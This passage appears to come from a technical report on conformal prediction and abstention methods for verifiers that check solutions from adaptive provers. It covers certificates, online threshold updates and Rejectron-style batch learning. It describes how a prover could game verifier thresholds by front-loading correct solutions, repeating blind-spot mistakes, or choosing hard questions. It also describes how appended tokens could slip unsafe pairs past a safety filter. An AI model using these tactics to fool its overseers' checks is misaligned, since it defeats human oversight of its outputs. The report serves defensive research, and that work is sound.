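*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks designed so that a small change in the input can't change the output much. If the output changes by at most L₁ times the change in the input, and the score changes by at most L₂ times the change in the output, then an input change of size at most r moves the score by at most L₁ · L₂ · r. Multiplying L₁ = 1, L₂ = 5 and r = 0.02 gives the 0.10 from the verifier example.

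On ImageNet, the method took 0.012 seconds per image and returned 111 labels on average. CAS took 7.9 seconds with 1,024 noisy copies and returned all 1,000 labels. The table lists the average set sizes at α = 10%. The networks and distances differ, so only the bottom two rows compare the methods directly.

| Method | Images | Distance | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ | CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 10 of 10 |
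| RSCP+, transformed scores | CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 2.3 of 10 |
| RSCP+, transformed scores | ImageNet | 0.25 | 59 of 1,000 |
| VRCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 4.5 of 10 |
| VRCP | CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 22.5 of 100 |
| CAS | ImageNet | 0.02 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | ImageNet | 0.02 | 111 of 1,000 |

Massena and colleagues exclude networks that use attention, because these generally have no limit on how fast their outputs change with the input. Most learned verifiers of mathematics are language models, which use attention, so the method can't be applied to them. Network verification doesn't scale to models of that size either, so smoothing is the remaining option.

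Massena and colleagues also propose keeping the ordinary sets and measuring how much an attack could reduce their coverage, as an alternative to using larger sets. For each case in a separate labelled sample, they check whether any allowed change could push the true label out of the set. The count gives a lower bound on coverage under attack that holds, with high probability, for all distances at once. Two earlier papers made this calculation on the calibration set. Massena and colleagues point out that this invalidates the bound, because the threshold was fitted to the same cases.

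### Weaker guarantees

Several methods return smaller sets or run faster in exchange for a weaker guarantee. *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the set contain the true label with probability 1 − α when the change is random. The algorithm draws many random changes to each calibration input and records a score that the true label reaches on most of them, say 94.7%. It then sets the threshold so that 95% of calibration inputs have a recorded score at or above it. Multiplying the two shares gives about 90%, the target. This would suit a verifier that reads scanned homework with random smudges, but it doesn't protect against a prover that looks for the most damaging change.

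Another option is to attack the calibration cases too. If the user's attack matches the adversary's, calibration and test cases are exchangeable again, which is also why calibrating on best-of-n winners worked for Balaji. The adversary's strength is usually unknown. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that a stronger calibration attack raises set coverage, and that coverage stays within a chosen band, such as 87% to 93%, over a range of test attack strengths. Strengthening the calibration attack shifts this range towards stronger test attacks but doesn't widen it. The result is an approximation for weak attacks, and it assumes that the adversary uses the same kind of attack as the user.

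*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes replacing robustness certificates with ProxC, which takes less computation. A robustness certificate guarantees that a model's prediction is the same for every input within distance r of the original. Computing one with smoothing can take about 2,000 runs of the model per input. ProxC instead adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the model's confidence is above a threshold.

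They set this threshold by running the compute-intensive certificate on a few hundred clean cases, which need no labels. Conformal risk control then limits how often the substitute approves a case that has no certificate. With α at 5%, r at 0.14 and σ at 0.5, the calibration target has to be about 2.7% to leave room for altered inputs. The result bounds the probability that an attack has changed the prediction and ProxC approves it. As with joint error, this probability is over all cases, not only the approved ones.

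On ImageNet, ProxC approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full certificate. It needed one run of the model for the approval and 50 more to choose the label.

A robustness certificate limits how much a prediction can change when the input changes, but it doesn't establish that the prediction is correct. If a verifier confidently accepts a wrong solution and every nearby version of it, the certificate will show only that the verdict is stable, so it won't detect the verifier's blind spot.

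### Token budgets for text

For text, distance can be the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the adversary inserts, deletes or replaces. Smoothing then replaces tokens at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety filter that judges a text and an image together. It uses pairs that the filter considers safe separately but unsafe in combination. The adversary tries to get such a pair past the filter by appending tokens to the text and slightly altering the image.

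The average certificate covered about three appended tokens, and almost no cases had a certificate covering five or more. When the adversary could replace tokens anywhere, the average was 0.3 tokens, or 1.0 if the image stayed fixed. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to switch the filter's decision. These averages exclude cases where no method gave a useful certificate. With the default settings, each case took about 500 seconds on a fast graphics processor.

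Zargarbashi and colleagues tested ProxC on news articles that a language model sorts into four topics. ProxC covers only insertions, while their full certificate also covers deletions and replacements.

| Token changes allowed | Articles with a full certificate | Articles approved by ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

At five tokens, ProxC approves fewer than 5% of the articles, so a 5% limit on false approvals would allow every approval to be false.

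Proofs are probably harder to smooth than news articles, because replacing a quarter of a proof's symbols invalidates it, while readers can often still identify an article's topic after a quarter of its words are replaced. The verifier's scores on the altered proofs would therefore provide little information about the original.

A much simpler bound exists if the adversary can only append text. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that the recipe has to cover the inputs the adversary could have started from, which may differ from those the adversary could reach. If the adversary can append up to 50 tokens, the clean text must be one of 51 candidates, namely the received text with its last 0 to 50 tokens removed. The verifier can score all 51 and accept only if the score for "wrong" is below the threshold on every candidate.

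This would protect against a prover that adds a sentence such as "An expert has checked this proof" to a wrong solution. The addition doesn't change the mathematics, so the label stays the same, as the theorem requires. However, removing the last 50 tokens of a correct proof often leaves it incomplete. A good verifier will give "wrong" a high score for the shortened proof, and will therefore abstain on the complete one.

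### Small edits that change the label

The assumption that the label stays the same fails for proofs even when the edit is very small. Replacing "less than" with "greater than" in one line can make a correct proof wrong, whereas changing a few colour values slightly doesn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

Using the recipe anyway would make the verifier abstain on nearly everything. Suppose a good verifier detects the altered line and gives "wrong" a score of 0.90 for that version. The altered proof is a small edit away from the correct one, so the upper bound for "wrong" on the correct proof is at least 0.90. The robust verifier therefore has to keep "wrong" in the set and abstain on the correct proof. One small edit can make almost any correct proof wrong, so a verifier that is better at detecting such errors accepts fewer proofs once it is made robust.

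The user could instead count only changes that can't affect correctness, such as renaming a variable throughout or changing the layout. The label would then stay the same by definition, and the guarantee would cover a prover that tries different presentations of one argument. If the list of such changes were short, the verifier could score every version and wouldn't need smoothing.

### Newly written proofs

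Most of the adaptive provers in this report write new solutions rather than edit existing ones. Robust set coverage applies to such a prover only if one can pair each new output with a clean case that comes from the original distribution, has the same label and lies within distance r. Zargarbashi and colleagues similarly require, for ProxC, that the clean inputs follow the distribution of the calibration cases and that the adversary not control that distribution.

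A prover that learns to write different proofs changes this distribution. If the original prover was right 80% of the time and the new one is right 20% of the time, at least 60% of the pairs must have different labels, however the proofs are paired. The guarantee still holds if we add the share of pairs that break the conditions to α, but here that would make the bound on joint error at least 60%, which is useless.

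Best-of-n selection also violates the condition. If the clean case is the first of eight draws, the submitted solution is usually one of the other seven. The two may differ by hundreds of tokens, far more than the certificates for text allow, and one may be right while the other is wrong.

The same problem arises when the prover has found a blind spot in the verifier. If the prover builds the overlooked division by zero from the earlier example into every solution, it doesn't need to alter any of them afterwards. Robustness to small changes limits what the adversary can do to each clean case, but not how often the clean cases contain the flaw.

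If r, the limit on how far the input can change, is large enough that any solution can be changed into any other, the verifier never accepts. Every solution is then within r of one that the verifier confidently marks as wrong, so "wrong" stays in every prediction set. A guarantee without a distance limit needs another assumption, such as El-Yaniv and Wiener's assumption that the true rule belongs to a known class.

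## Recalibrating while the prover responds

A certificate for a prover that has already adapted stays valid only until the prover changes again. The user can instead keep updating the threshold. Some methods predict how the prover will respond and add a margin to the threshold to allow for it. Others assume nothing about the response and tighten the threshold after each mistake, so they need a steady supply of grades.

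### Lowering the threshold in steps

When a bank changes its lending rule, applicants change how they present themselves, and the bank's data on defaults go out of date. Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends threshold certificates to this situation by letting the distribution of cases depend on the threshold in use.

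Their procedure starts with a threshold so strict that the verifier accepts nothing, and lowers it in rounds. In each round, the user grades a sample of cases collected under the current threshold. The next threshold is the lowest one that satisfies

measured error + sampling margin + τ · (drop in threshold) ≤ α.

For a verifier, the measured error would be the share of sampled cases that are wrong and would pass the new threshold. The last term allows for the prover's response. The user has to set τ at least as high as the sensitivity constant that bounds how fast the distribution of losses changes as the threshold moves. If that constant is 0.5, the prover's response to a 0.02 drop in the threshold can add at most 1 percentage point to joint error.

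Suppose the target error α is 2%, the measured error just below the current threshold is 0.6%, and the sampling margin is 0.4 points. That leaves 1 point for the prover's response, so with τ at 0.5 the threshold can fall by 0.02. The user then collects new cases and repeats the calculation until the steps become too small to matter. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold used meets the target and the final error is within a chosen distance of it.

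Li and colleagues tested the procedure on credit applications with simulated applicant responses. The system approved applicants whose predicted risk was low enough and sent the rest to a human reviewer. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough to get them approved. With 2,000 applications per round and a 30% target, the error stayed below the target whenever τ was at least the sensitivity constant, and for some lower values of τ.

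Li and colleagues could check the constant τ in that test because they had written the response themselves. τ is usually unknown, and they suggest estimating its size from knowledge of the problem. For an adaptive prover, there may be no such constant. Suppose a prover can write flawed proofs that score 0.94. It has no reason to submit them while the threshold is 0.95, but it might submit nothing else once the threshold falls to 0.93. Joint error could then jump from almost zero to 100% as the threshold drops by 0.02, so τ would have to be at least 50. With τ that high and 1 percentage point of error to spare, the threshold could fall by only 0.0002 per round.

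The procedure also assumes that the prover's response depends only on the threshold. A prover that keeps training while the threshold is fixed violates this assumption.

### Listing what the prover can change

In *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) ask the user to list the ways people might alter their inputs. For each calibration case, the method applies every listed alteration and records the highest resulting nonconformity of the true label. It then sets q from these values in the usual way. By the rank argument, the prediction set for a new case contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, whichever listed alteration the person chooses.

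This resembles the methods for robustness to small input changes, but it uses a model of people's aims instead of a distance limit. For example, the user can assume that people weigh the benefit of a better prediction against the effort of changing their data. Or the user can simulate a search in which each person repeatedly tries several small random changes and keeps the most useful one.

In a two-label spam detection test where spammers altered their emails to avoid the label "spam", ordinary prediction sets contained the true label only 15% of the time, against a target of 90%. The new method reached 91%, but its sets had 1.06 more labels on average. Training the underlying classifier to expect such alterations reduced the increase to 0.38. When the simulated people searched for longer than the user had planned, the guarantee generally failed unless the planned search was already long.

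Csillag and colleagues assume that the alterations may depend on the score but not on the threshold. They consider this a mild restriction, because the list can include the best alteration for each possible threshold. They also assume that the alterations don't change the true label. An email remains spam after its sender rewords it, but the assumption fails for a prover that writes new proofs, as it did for the methods that allow small input changes.

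### Limiting the prover

A user who also runs the prover, as a developer does when training one, can calculate how likely the prover is to write any given solution and can control how far it moves from an earlier version. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses both facts. A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability, such as a language model with fixed sampling settings.

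The method starts from a safe policy, whose average loss is already within the target, and an untested optimised policy. It caps the probability of each output under the optimised policy at β times its probability under the safe one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. As β increases, the result moves from nearly the safe policy to the optimised policy. The user samples by drawing outputs from one of the two policies and discarding some at random so that the rest follow the rescaled probabilities.

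To choose β, the method weights each graded output from the safe policy by how much more likely it is under the capped policy. It also adds a hypothetical output with the largest possible loss and weight. It raises β in steps and stops before the weighted average loss exceeds α.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the safe prover's solutions falls in the verifier's blind spot and the rest are right, while half of the optimised prover's solutions fall in it. For simplicity, "right" and "blind spot" are each a single output. The blind spot's share is 0.4% when β is 2 and 3.8% when β is 20. If the user has 1,000 graded solutions from the safe prover, none of them in the blind spot, and a 2% target, the method stops at a β of about 10, where the blind spot's share is 2.0%. The method needs no graded example of the blind spot here because it can detect that the optimised prover has made some output far more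 likely, and it treats that output as wrong.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss exceeds α by at most an amount that depends on how much β would change if one calibration case were replaced. The proof requires exact weights, which take too long to compute over many rounds, so their experiments used approximations. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols in a simulation of molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the task. The method kept this share under control, and tolerances somewhat above 60%, which are far looser than a user of a verifier would want, gave slightly better designs than no control.

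In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) replace the average guarantee with one that holds with probability 1 − δ. They estimate the loss of every candidate policy, add a margin for the largest underestimate among them, and use a known safe policy if no candidate passes. The guarantee is approximate for finite samples and becomes exact only as the data grow without limit.

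One of their tests is close to selective prediction. A language model answered questions about safety and could refuse some of them. The target error rate among answered questions was 10%, and δ was 20%. The method met the target in the required share of 200 simulated histories. But the sequence of models was fixed in advance, so the models did not respond to the control.

These methods can suit a developer who trains the prover and can see its output probabilities, but not someone who receives only finished text or whose prover selects privately among many drafts. Long solutions are a problem even for the developer. In the earlier example, where the prover gives each of 500 words a 5% higher probability, the whole text becomes about 40 billion times as likely. With β at 10, the user would keep such a solution about once in four billion draws, so the prover could hardly move away from the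 safe policy. The theorem of Guo and colleagues also requires every policy to give every possible output at least some fixed minimum probability, which is unrealistic for whole proofs.

### Correcting the threshold after each mistake

Adaptive conformal inference needs no model of the response. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target α with a working level that changes after every case:

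αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α at 5% and γ at 0.005, each miss lowers the working level by 0.00475, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.00025, so one miss cancels out 19 successes.

For any sequence of T cases, even one that an adversary picks, the share of misses differs from α by at most

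(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof is short. When the working level falls below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so the level rises. When the level is above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change is γ times the difference between the allowed and the actual number of misses, so that difference is also bounded. Starting from a level of 5%, the formula gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points after 10,000 cases.

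Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of stock-market volatility with a target miss rate of 10%. Over two-year windows, the miss rate varied no more than it would if misses were independent. Sets with a fixed level failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The rule handled large changes in this test, but the test included no adversary trying to make the forecasts fail.

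A verifier can use the same rule to limit joint error. It accepts a solution if the score is at least 1 − αₜ, and errₜ is 1 only when it accepts a wrong one. When αₜ is below 0, it accepts nothing. The argument for the upper bound still holds, so the verifier accepts at most 511 wrong solutions in 10,000 cases, which is the 500 that the target permits plus 11.

### What a long-run average permits

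According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), this guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of cases. The difference is large when the prover chooses its cases.

Suppose the prover submits 9,500 correct solutions, followed by 500 wrong ones that fall in the verifier's blind spot and score near 1. The correct solutions raise the working level to about 2.4, high enough for the verifier to accept all 500 wrong solutions in a row. Joint error is then exactly 5%. Capping the level at 1 shortens the longest such run to 211. The prover could also save its mistakes for the problems that matter most.

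If the prover submits only wrong solutions that fall in the verifier's blind spot, the verifier accepts about one in twenty. Each declined solution counts as a success and raises the level, until the verifier accepts another mistake. Joint error is again about 5%, although every accepted solution is wrong.

A verifier can meet its target miss rate without being useful. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, point out that alternating between the largest possible set and the empty set can always achieve the target rate. With a 5% target and two labels, the verifier would return both labels for 19 cases out of 20 and no label for the other, without reading any of the cases.

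Misses and set sizes can be studied together as a repeated game in which the forecaster picks a level each round and an opponent picks the outcome. Blackwell's theory of approachability describes which combinations of average payoffs a player can force in the long run, whatever the opponent does. A strategy based on this theory always achieves the right share of misses. If the cases are exchangeable, its intervals are also about as short as those of ordinary conformal prediction, and the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance whether they are exchangeable. Against an unrestricted opponent, however, the only bound on the average length is the full range of possible values. For a verifier with two labels, this corresponds to abstaining every time.

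*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) shows how many extra misses a forecaster may have to tolerate to keep its intervals short. The benchmark is the shortest fixed interval that would have met the target in hindsight. On exchangeable data, a forecaster can match that length with almost no extra misses. On arbitrary sequences, keeping every interval within μ times that length can multiply the number of misses by about ln(1/w)/ln μ, where w is the smallest width of interest as a share of the range. With μ = 5 and w = 0.001, the ratio is 4.3, up to a constant factor. Srinivas also proves that no single method can be optimal for both kinds of data. These results are for numerical intervals and don't carry over directly to accepting and abstaining, but they make it unlikely that a better update rule would close the gap.

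### Learning from accepted cases only

One way to handle declined cases is to change the working level only when the verifier accepts. This controls selective error, since accepted mistakes can't exceed 5% of acceptances plus 11, but it can leave the verifier declining everything permanently. If the verifier accepts 11 wrong solutions at the start, its level falls below 0. It then accepts nothing, so it gets no more feedback and the level never recovers.

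Lee, Jung and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, deal with this by choosing thresholds at random. In their setting, a language model either answers a question or says that it doesn't know. The user marks each answer as good or bad, and the system learns nothing about the questions it declined. An adversary may choose each question based on everything that has happened so far, but must do so before the system draws its threshold.

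The algorithm, ExAUL, keeps a weight for each of 1,000 thresholds and draws one with probability proportional to its weight. It then reduces the weights of thresholds with higher losses. With a 5% target and 30,000 questions, a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer 0.994 and an abstention 0.055. These losses are nearly those of Chow's rule with a penalty for abstaining slightly above the target.

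Each mark gives the loss for many thresholds. If the model answers with a score of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same answer, so the user's mark applies to all of them. If the model abstains, this gives the loss for every threshold above the score, since those would have led to an abstention too. It doesn't show whether a lower threshold would have let through a right or wrong answer. To compensate, the algorithm gives more weight to losses it had little chance of observing. Without sharing marks between thresholds, the main term in the bound would be about 32 times as large (the square root of 1,000).

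Lee and colleagues prove that the number of wrong answers exceeds α times the number of answers by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the number of questions. The bound is loose for short runs. If the target is 5%, δ is 10% and the verifier answers 60% of questions, the bound allows a selective error of about 17% after 30,000 questions and 7% after a million. If a prover submitted only blind-spot solutions, the bound would allow the verifier to accept about 2,150 out of 30,000, all of them wrong.

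In experiments with GPT-5.4, the algorithm did much better than the bound requires. In one experiment, a language model saw the system's past decisions and chose trivia questions to make the system fail. It began with hard questions, which led the system to abstain more often. It then mixed hard questions on which the system's model was overconfident with easy ones on which that model was underconfident. Selective error stayed below the 20% target over 15,000 questions. In simulated conversations about text passages, selective error was about 11% after 15,000 questions and still falling toward the 10% target. Without abstention, the error rate was about 19%.

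The results were worse when most questions came from the harder of two datasets. The table gives the selective error after 60,000 questions, with a 10% target.

| Share of questions from the harder dataset | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

Whatever the mix, selective error was between 16% and 21% on the harder dataset and between 5% and 7% on the easier one. When easy questions dominated, overall error met the target even though answers to hard questions were wrong about twice as often as the target allows. A prover that can choose its problems could exploit this difference.

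### Grades for accepted solutions

Adaptive conformal inference and ExAUL both require checking whether accepted cases were right, but people use a verifier to avoid checking those cases. In the running example, experts already look at the 388 solutions that the verifier declines. Updating the threshold after every mistake would require grades for the other 612 as well, and with those grades the user wouldn't need the verifier.

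Sometimes the grades arrive without extra work, as when a program that the verifier accepted later crashes. Otherwise, the user can grade a random sample. Suppose the user grades each accepted solution with probability 10%, the prover cannot predict which ones, and each mistake found counts as ten in the update rule. The expected number of accepted mistakes in 10,000 cases is then at most 520, compared with 511 when the user grades every accepted solution. Sampling reduces the grading by 90%, but the user must keep grading, because the threshold goes out of date if the prover changes after grading stops.

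Late grades weaken the bound further. If each grade arrives 1,000 cases after the verifier's decision, the prover can get up to 1,000 more mistakes accepted before the threshold changes. A delay that long is possible during training, when a prover may submit 1,000 solutions before an expert has read one.

The grades also have to be right. Lee and colleagues used a small language model to mark answers against reference answers, and its marks differed from those of human annotators on about 8% of a sample. That is more than the total error a 5% target allows. An expert who checks a new proof has no reference answer and may miss the same flaw the verifier missed. The update rule then counts the mistake as a success and loosens the threshold.

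## Abstention when test cases are arbitrary

A theory from 2020 uses ungraded solutions, which are much easier to obtain than graded ones, to limit a verifier's mistakes on test cases of any kind, including newly written ones. The verifier processes a whole batch of new cases before it decides where to abstain. The theory relies on a strong assumption about the rule that separates right solutions from wrong ones.

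### Repeating one accepted mistake

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) starts from a weakness in any abstention rule fixed in advance. If the rule accepts even one wrong solution, an adversary who finds it can submit it repeatedly. Every accepted solution is then wrong, even if the rule rarely makes mistakes on ordinary cases. Banning exact duplicates doesn't help much, because small variations often pass too. Spammers, for example, get past filters for explicit images by continually generating variations.

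This strategy can be detected, however, because a thousand nearly identical solutions are suspicious as a group even if each one looks normal. A user who waits for the whole batch before choosing where to abstain can abstain on the entire group without knowing whether its solutions are right. Learning theorists call a method transductive if it receives the unlabelled test cases together with the training examples. A transductive learner still needs to be able to abstain, because otherwise it has to guess on cases unlike anything in its training data.

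### PQ learning

In PQ learning, the graded examples come from a distribution P and the test cases from a distribution Q, which can be anything. The learner receives n graded examples and n ungraded test cases. It returns a classifier and a set of cases on which to use it. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of P declined + share of Q accepted and misclassified ≤ ε.

The second share is a joint error. The same rule must determine the true label under both P and Q, and it must belong to a known class. El-Yaniv and Wiener made the same assumption for their learner, which answers only where all remaining rules agree.

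Suppose each solution has one measurable feature, a number between 0 and 100, and a solution is wrong exactly when that number lies in some unknown interval. If the graded examples include some wrong solutions, El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner abstains only when a new solution's number falls between the wrong examples and the nearest right example on either side.

Now suppose the sample missed the blind spot, so all 1,000 graded solutions are right. The blind-spot interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring graded solutions, so a learner that requires unanimity would decline every new case. With a batch of 1,000 test cases, the learner can instead count how many fall in each gap. It declines the cases in any gap that holds more than 20 and calls the rest right. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, wherever the prover puts its solutions. If the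 batch came from the same distribution as the graded solutions, the chance that the learner declined any case would be below 1 in 2,000.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to any class of rules with limited complexity. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes the graded examples, the batch and an error limit ε:

1. Find a rule h in the class that fits the graded examples.
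2. Among the rules that agree with h on every graded example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most remaining test cases.
3. If they disagree on at most a share ε of the batch, stop and use h on the remaining cases. Otherwise, decline every case on which they disagree and return to step 2.

In the interval example, h could label every solution correct. If the prover puts 300 of its 1,000 solutions in one gap, c is an interval covering that gap, and Rejectron abstains on all 300. If the fullest remaining gap holds nine solutions and ε is 2%, the algorithm stops, and at most nine mistakes remain.

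Step 2 amounts to ordinary training on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains each remaining test case once, labeled with the opposite of h's verdict, and each graded example n + 1 times, labeled with h's verdict. The repetition ensures that all the test cases together can't outweigh a single graded example. In each round, more than a share ε of the batch is declined, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

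The error limit holds for every possible batch because the true rule is always a candidate for c. The true rule fits the graded examples, so it agrees with h on all of them. If h's errors on the remaining cases made up more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on those cases, and the algorithm could not stop.

Rejectron declines few ordinary test cases because it never declines a graded example, and both come from the same distribution. If the class is simple enough, it is unlikely to contain rules that would accept every graded example but decline many ordinary test cases.

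### How many graded examples it takes

The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, d, the size of the largest set of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because any interval that contains the outer two of three points must also contain the middle one.

The guarantee holds against an adversary who knows the graded examples, the true rule, the classifier h and the algorithm. This adversary starts with n ordinary test cases and replaces as many as it likes. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron still misclassifies at most a share ε* of the batch, and its abstention rule would decline at most a share ε* of the original ordinary cases, where

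ε* = √(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n.

The table gives this limit for δ = 10%.

| Graded examples, and test cases in the batch | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.3% | 47.2% | no limit |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | 16.9% | 53.5% |
| 100,000 | 2.7% | 5.9% | 18.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.5% |

When training and test cases come from the same distribution, the error of ordinary learning falls roughly in proportion to d/n. When test cases are arbitrary, the limit falls only in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many graded examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this rate is unavoidable in general. For every d there is a class for which errors and ordinary abstentions together stay above a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited ungraded test cases.

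The user can accept more abstentions in return for fewer errors. With d = 10 and a million cases of each kind, lowering the error limit to 1% raises the limit on ordinary abstentions to about 4.2%.

Because the error limit applies to the whole batch, selective error can be much higher than that limit. If Rejectron declines 97% of a batch, a 2% limit allows two thirds of the accepted cases to be wrong. The user also has to rerun the algorithm on each new batch. Otherwise, a prover that learns which mistakes passed can fill the next batch with copies of them.

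### Abstentions on the adversary's own cases

Rejectron limits abstentions on ordinary cases but not on the batch as a whole. No method could limit both errors and abstentions on an arbitrary batch. If a prover puts all its solutions in one gap of the interval example, they could all be right or all be wrong, and the graded examples would be the same either way. So the learner has to decline nearly all of them to be sure of few mistakes.

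The share of Q that the learner declines is at most the share of P it declines plus the total variation distance between P and Q. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a bound that is often more useful for best-of-n. If no case is more than Λ times as likely under Q as under P, the learner declines at most Λ times as large a share of Q as of P. Best-of-8 makes no solution more than eight times as likely as in a single draw, so if the rule declines 1% of single solutions, it declines at most 8% of the solutions that best-of-8 selects.

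Training has no such limit. If a prover learns a new and better way of writing proofs, the verifier could decline all of them. The user can't tell this improvement from a newly found blind spot without grading some of the proofs.

### Noisy labels

The theorem above assumes that some rule in the class fits every label. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a class whose best rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, both in training and at test time. Whatever the learner does, errors and ordinary abstentions can then add up to at least √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%.

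Rejectron's proven limits are much weaker. At η = 1%, they allow errors on 30% of test cases and abstentions on 57% of ordinary ones, even with unlimited data. Small imperfections in the class therefore matter far more than they do in ordinary learning, where error can come close to η.

Random grading mistakes are easier to handle, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The learner first fits a rule to a separate noisy sample and uses it to correct the labels of the n examples that Rejectron needs. But the size of the noisy sample in the proof grows with n², so correcting 10,000 labels would take at least on the order of 100 million noisy examples.

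### A test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 handwritten examples of eight lower-case letters. To build an adversarial test set, they took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel slightly in each copy. They mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters.

SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain, was trained without access to the test set. Its error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% on the adversarial set, although it abstained on about a fifth of the ordinary letters and about a quarter of the adversarial set. On another test set, in which half of the letters were capitals, its error rate was only 0.8%.

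The batch method in this experiment was a simplified version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that chooses where to abstain without the training labels. It trained a second model to tell training letters from test letters, and declined the letters that this model confidently identified as test letters. With a suitable threshold, it declined few ordinary letters and made few mistakes on either test set. However, the theorem does not cover this version. Without new labels, the user can measure how often each threshold declines ordinary letters, but not how many errors remain on the test set. An attack that uses thousands of near-copies is also about the easiest kind to notice.

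### Later work on batches

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) report in *Two Heads are Better than One* that the 2020 method did poorly with deep networks under attacks designed for learners that see the test batch. For learners that both see the batch and can abstain, they prove an error limit that shrinks with d/n instead of its square root, but only for small changes to the input. For the same data, this limit holds for changes three times as large as those allowed by the earlier guarantee for learners that see the batch but can't abstain.

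The learner first has to find a classifier whose verdicts stay the same throughout a small region around each altered input. Such a classifier may not exist, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. A practical method based on this idea reached 73.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, counting an abstention on an altered image as a success. The best earlier robust accuracy was 66.6%. Neither the theorem nor the CIFAR-10 result covers newly written proofs.

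Another approach is to accept or decline the whole batch. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers introduced this simpler task in the hope of faster algorithms, but that Patel and colleagues recently showed it is equivalent to PQ learning if one assumes nothing about the distribution.

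### Cases that arrive one at a time

Many verifiers have to respond before a batch is complete. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream in which some cases are clean draws from one distribution and an adversary injects the rest. The adversary can inject any number of cases of any kind, but every label follows the same true rule. For each case, the learner gives a label or abstains, then sees the true label but never finds out whether the case was injected. It is penalized for every mistake, but for abstaining only on clean cases.

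For example, when the correct rule is a cutoff on a line, the adversary can force a learner that always answers to keep making mistakes by submitting cases from the region where the cutoff might still lie. El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner abstains throughout this region, so it makes no mistakes. It also abstains on few clean cases. Among the first i clean cases, only the nearest one on each side of the cutoff could have fallen in the region if it had arrived last. Clean cases are exchangeable, so the latest one falls there with probability at most 2/i, which adds up to at most about 20 abstentions on average over 10,000 clean cases. Injected cases don't weaken this bound, because they carry true labels and so can only shrink the region.

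The argument resembles the rank argument behind conformal prediction, but only the clean cases must be exchangeable. For intervals, this learner might abstain on nearly every case, as in the earlier example. Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner risk an answer when a mistake would be very informative.

The algorithm for general classes requires knowing the clean distribution. It measures uncertainty by the probability that the remaining rules could label k random clean cases in every possible way. For each new case, it calculates what this probability would become under each label. It abstains if the probability would stay high under both. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave the probability higher, so a mistake reduces it by a constant factor.

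Blanchard and colleagues improved this by combining all values of k in one weighted sum. In a stream of T cases, their learner makes at most

d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

mistakes, and on average abstains on at most two clean cases. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, that is at most 320 mistakes, even if the adversary injected nearly every case. A user could approximate the clean distribution from a large store of ungraded solutions that the prover wrote before it adapted, though the theorem assumes exact knowledge.

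### Unknown distributions and a correction

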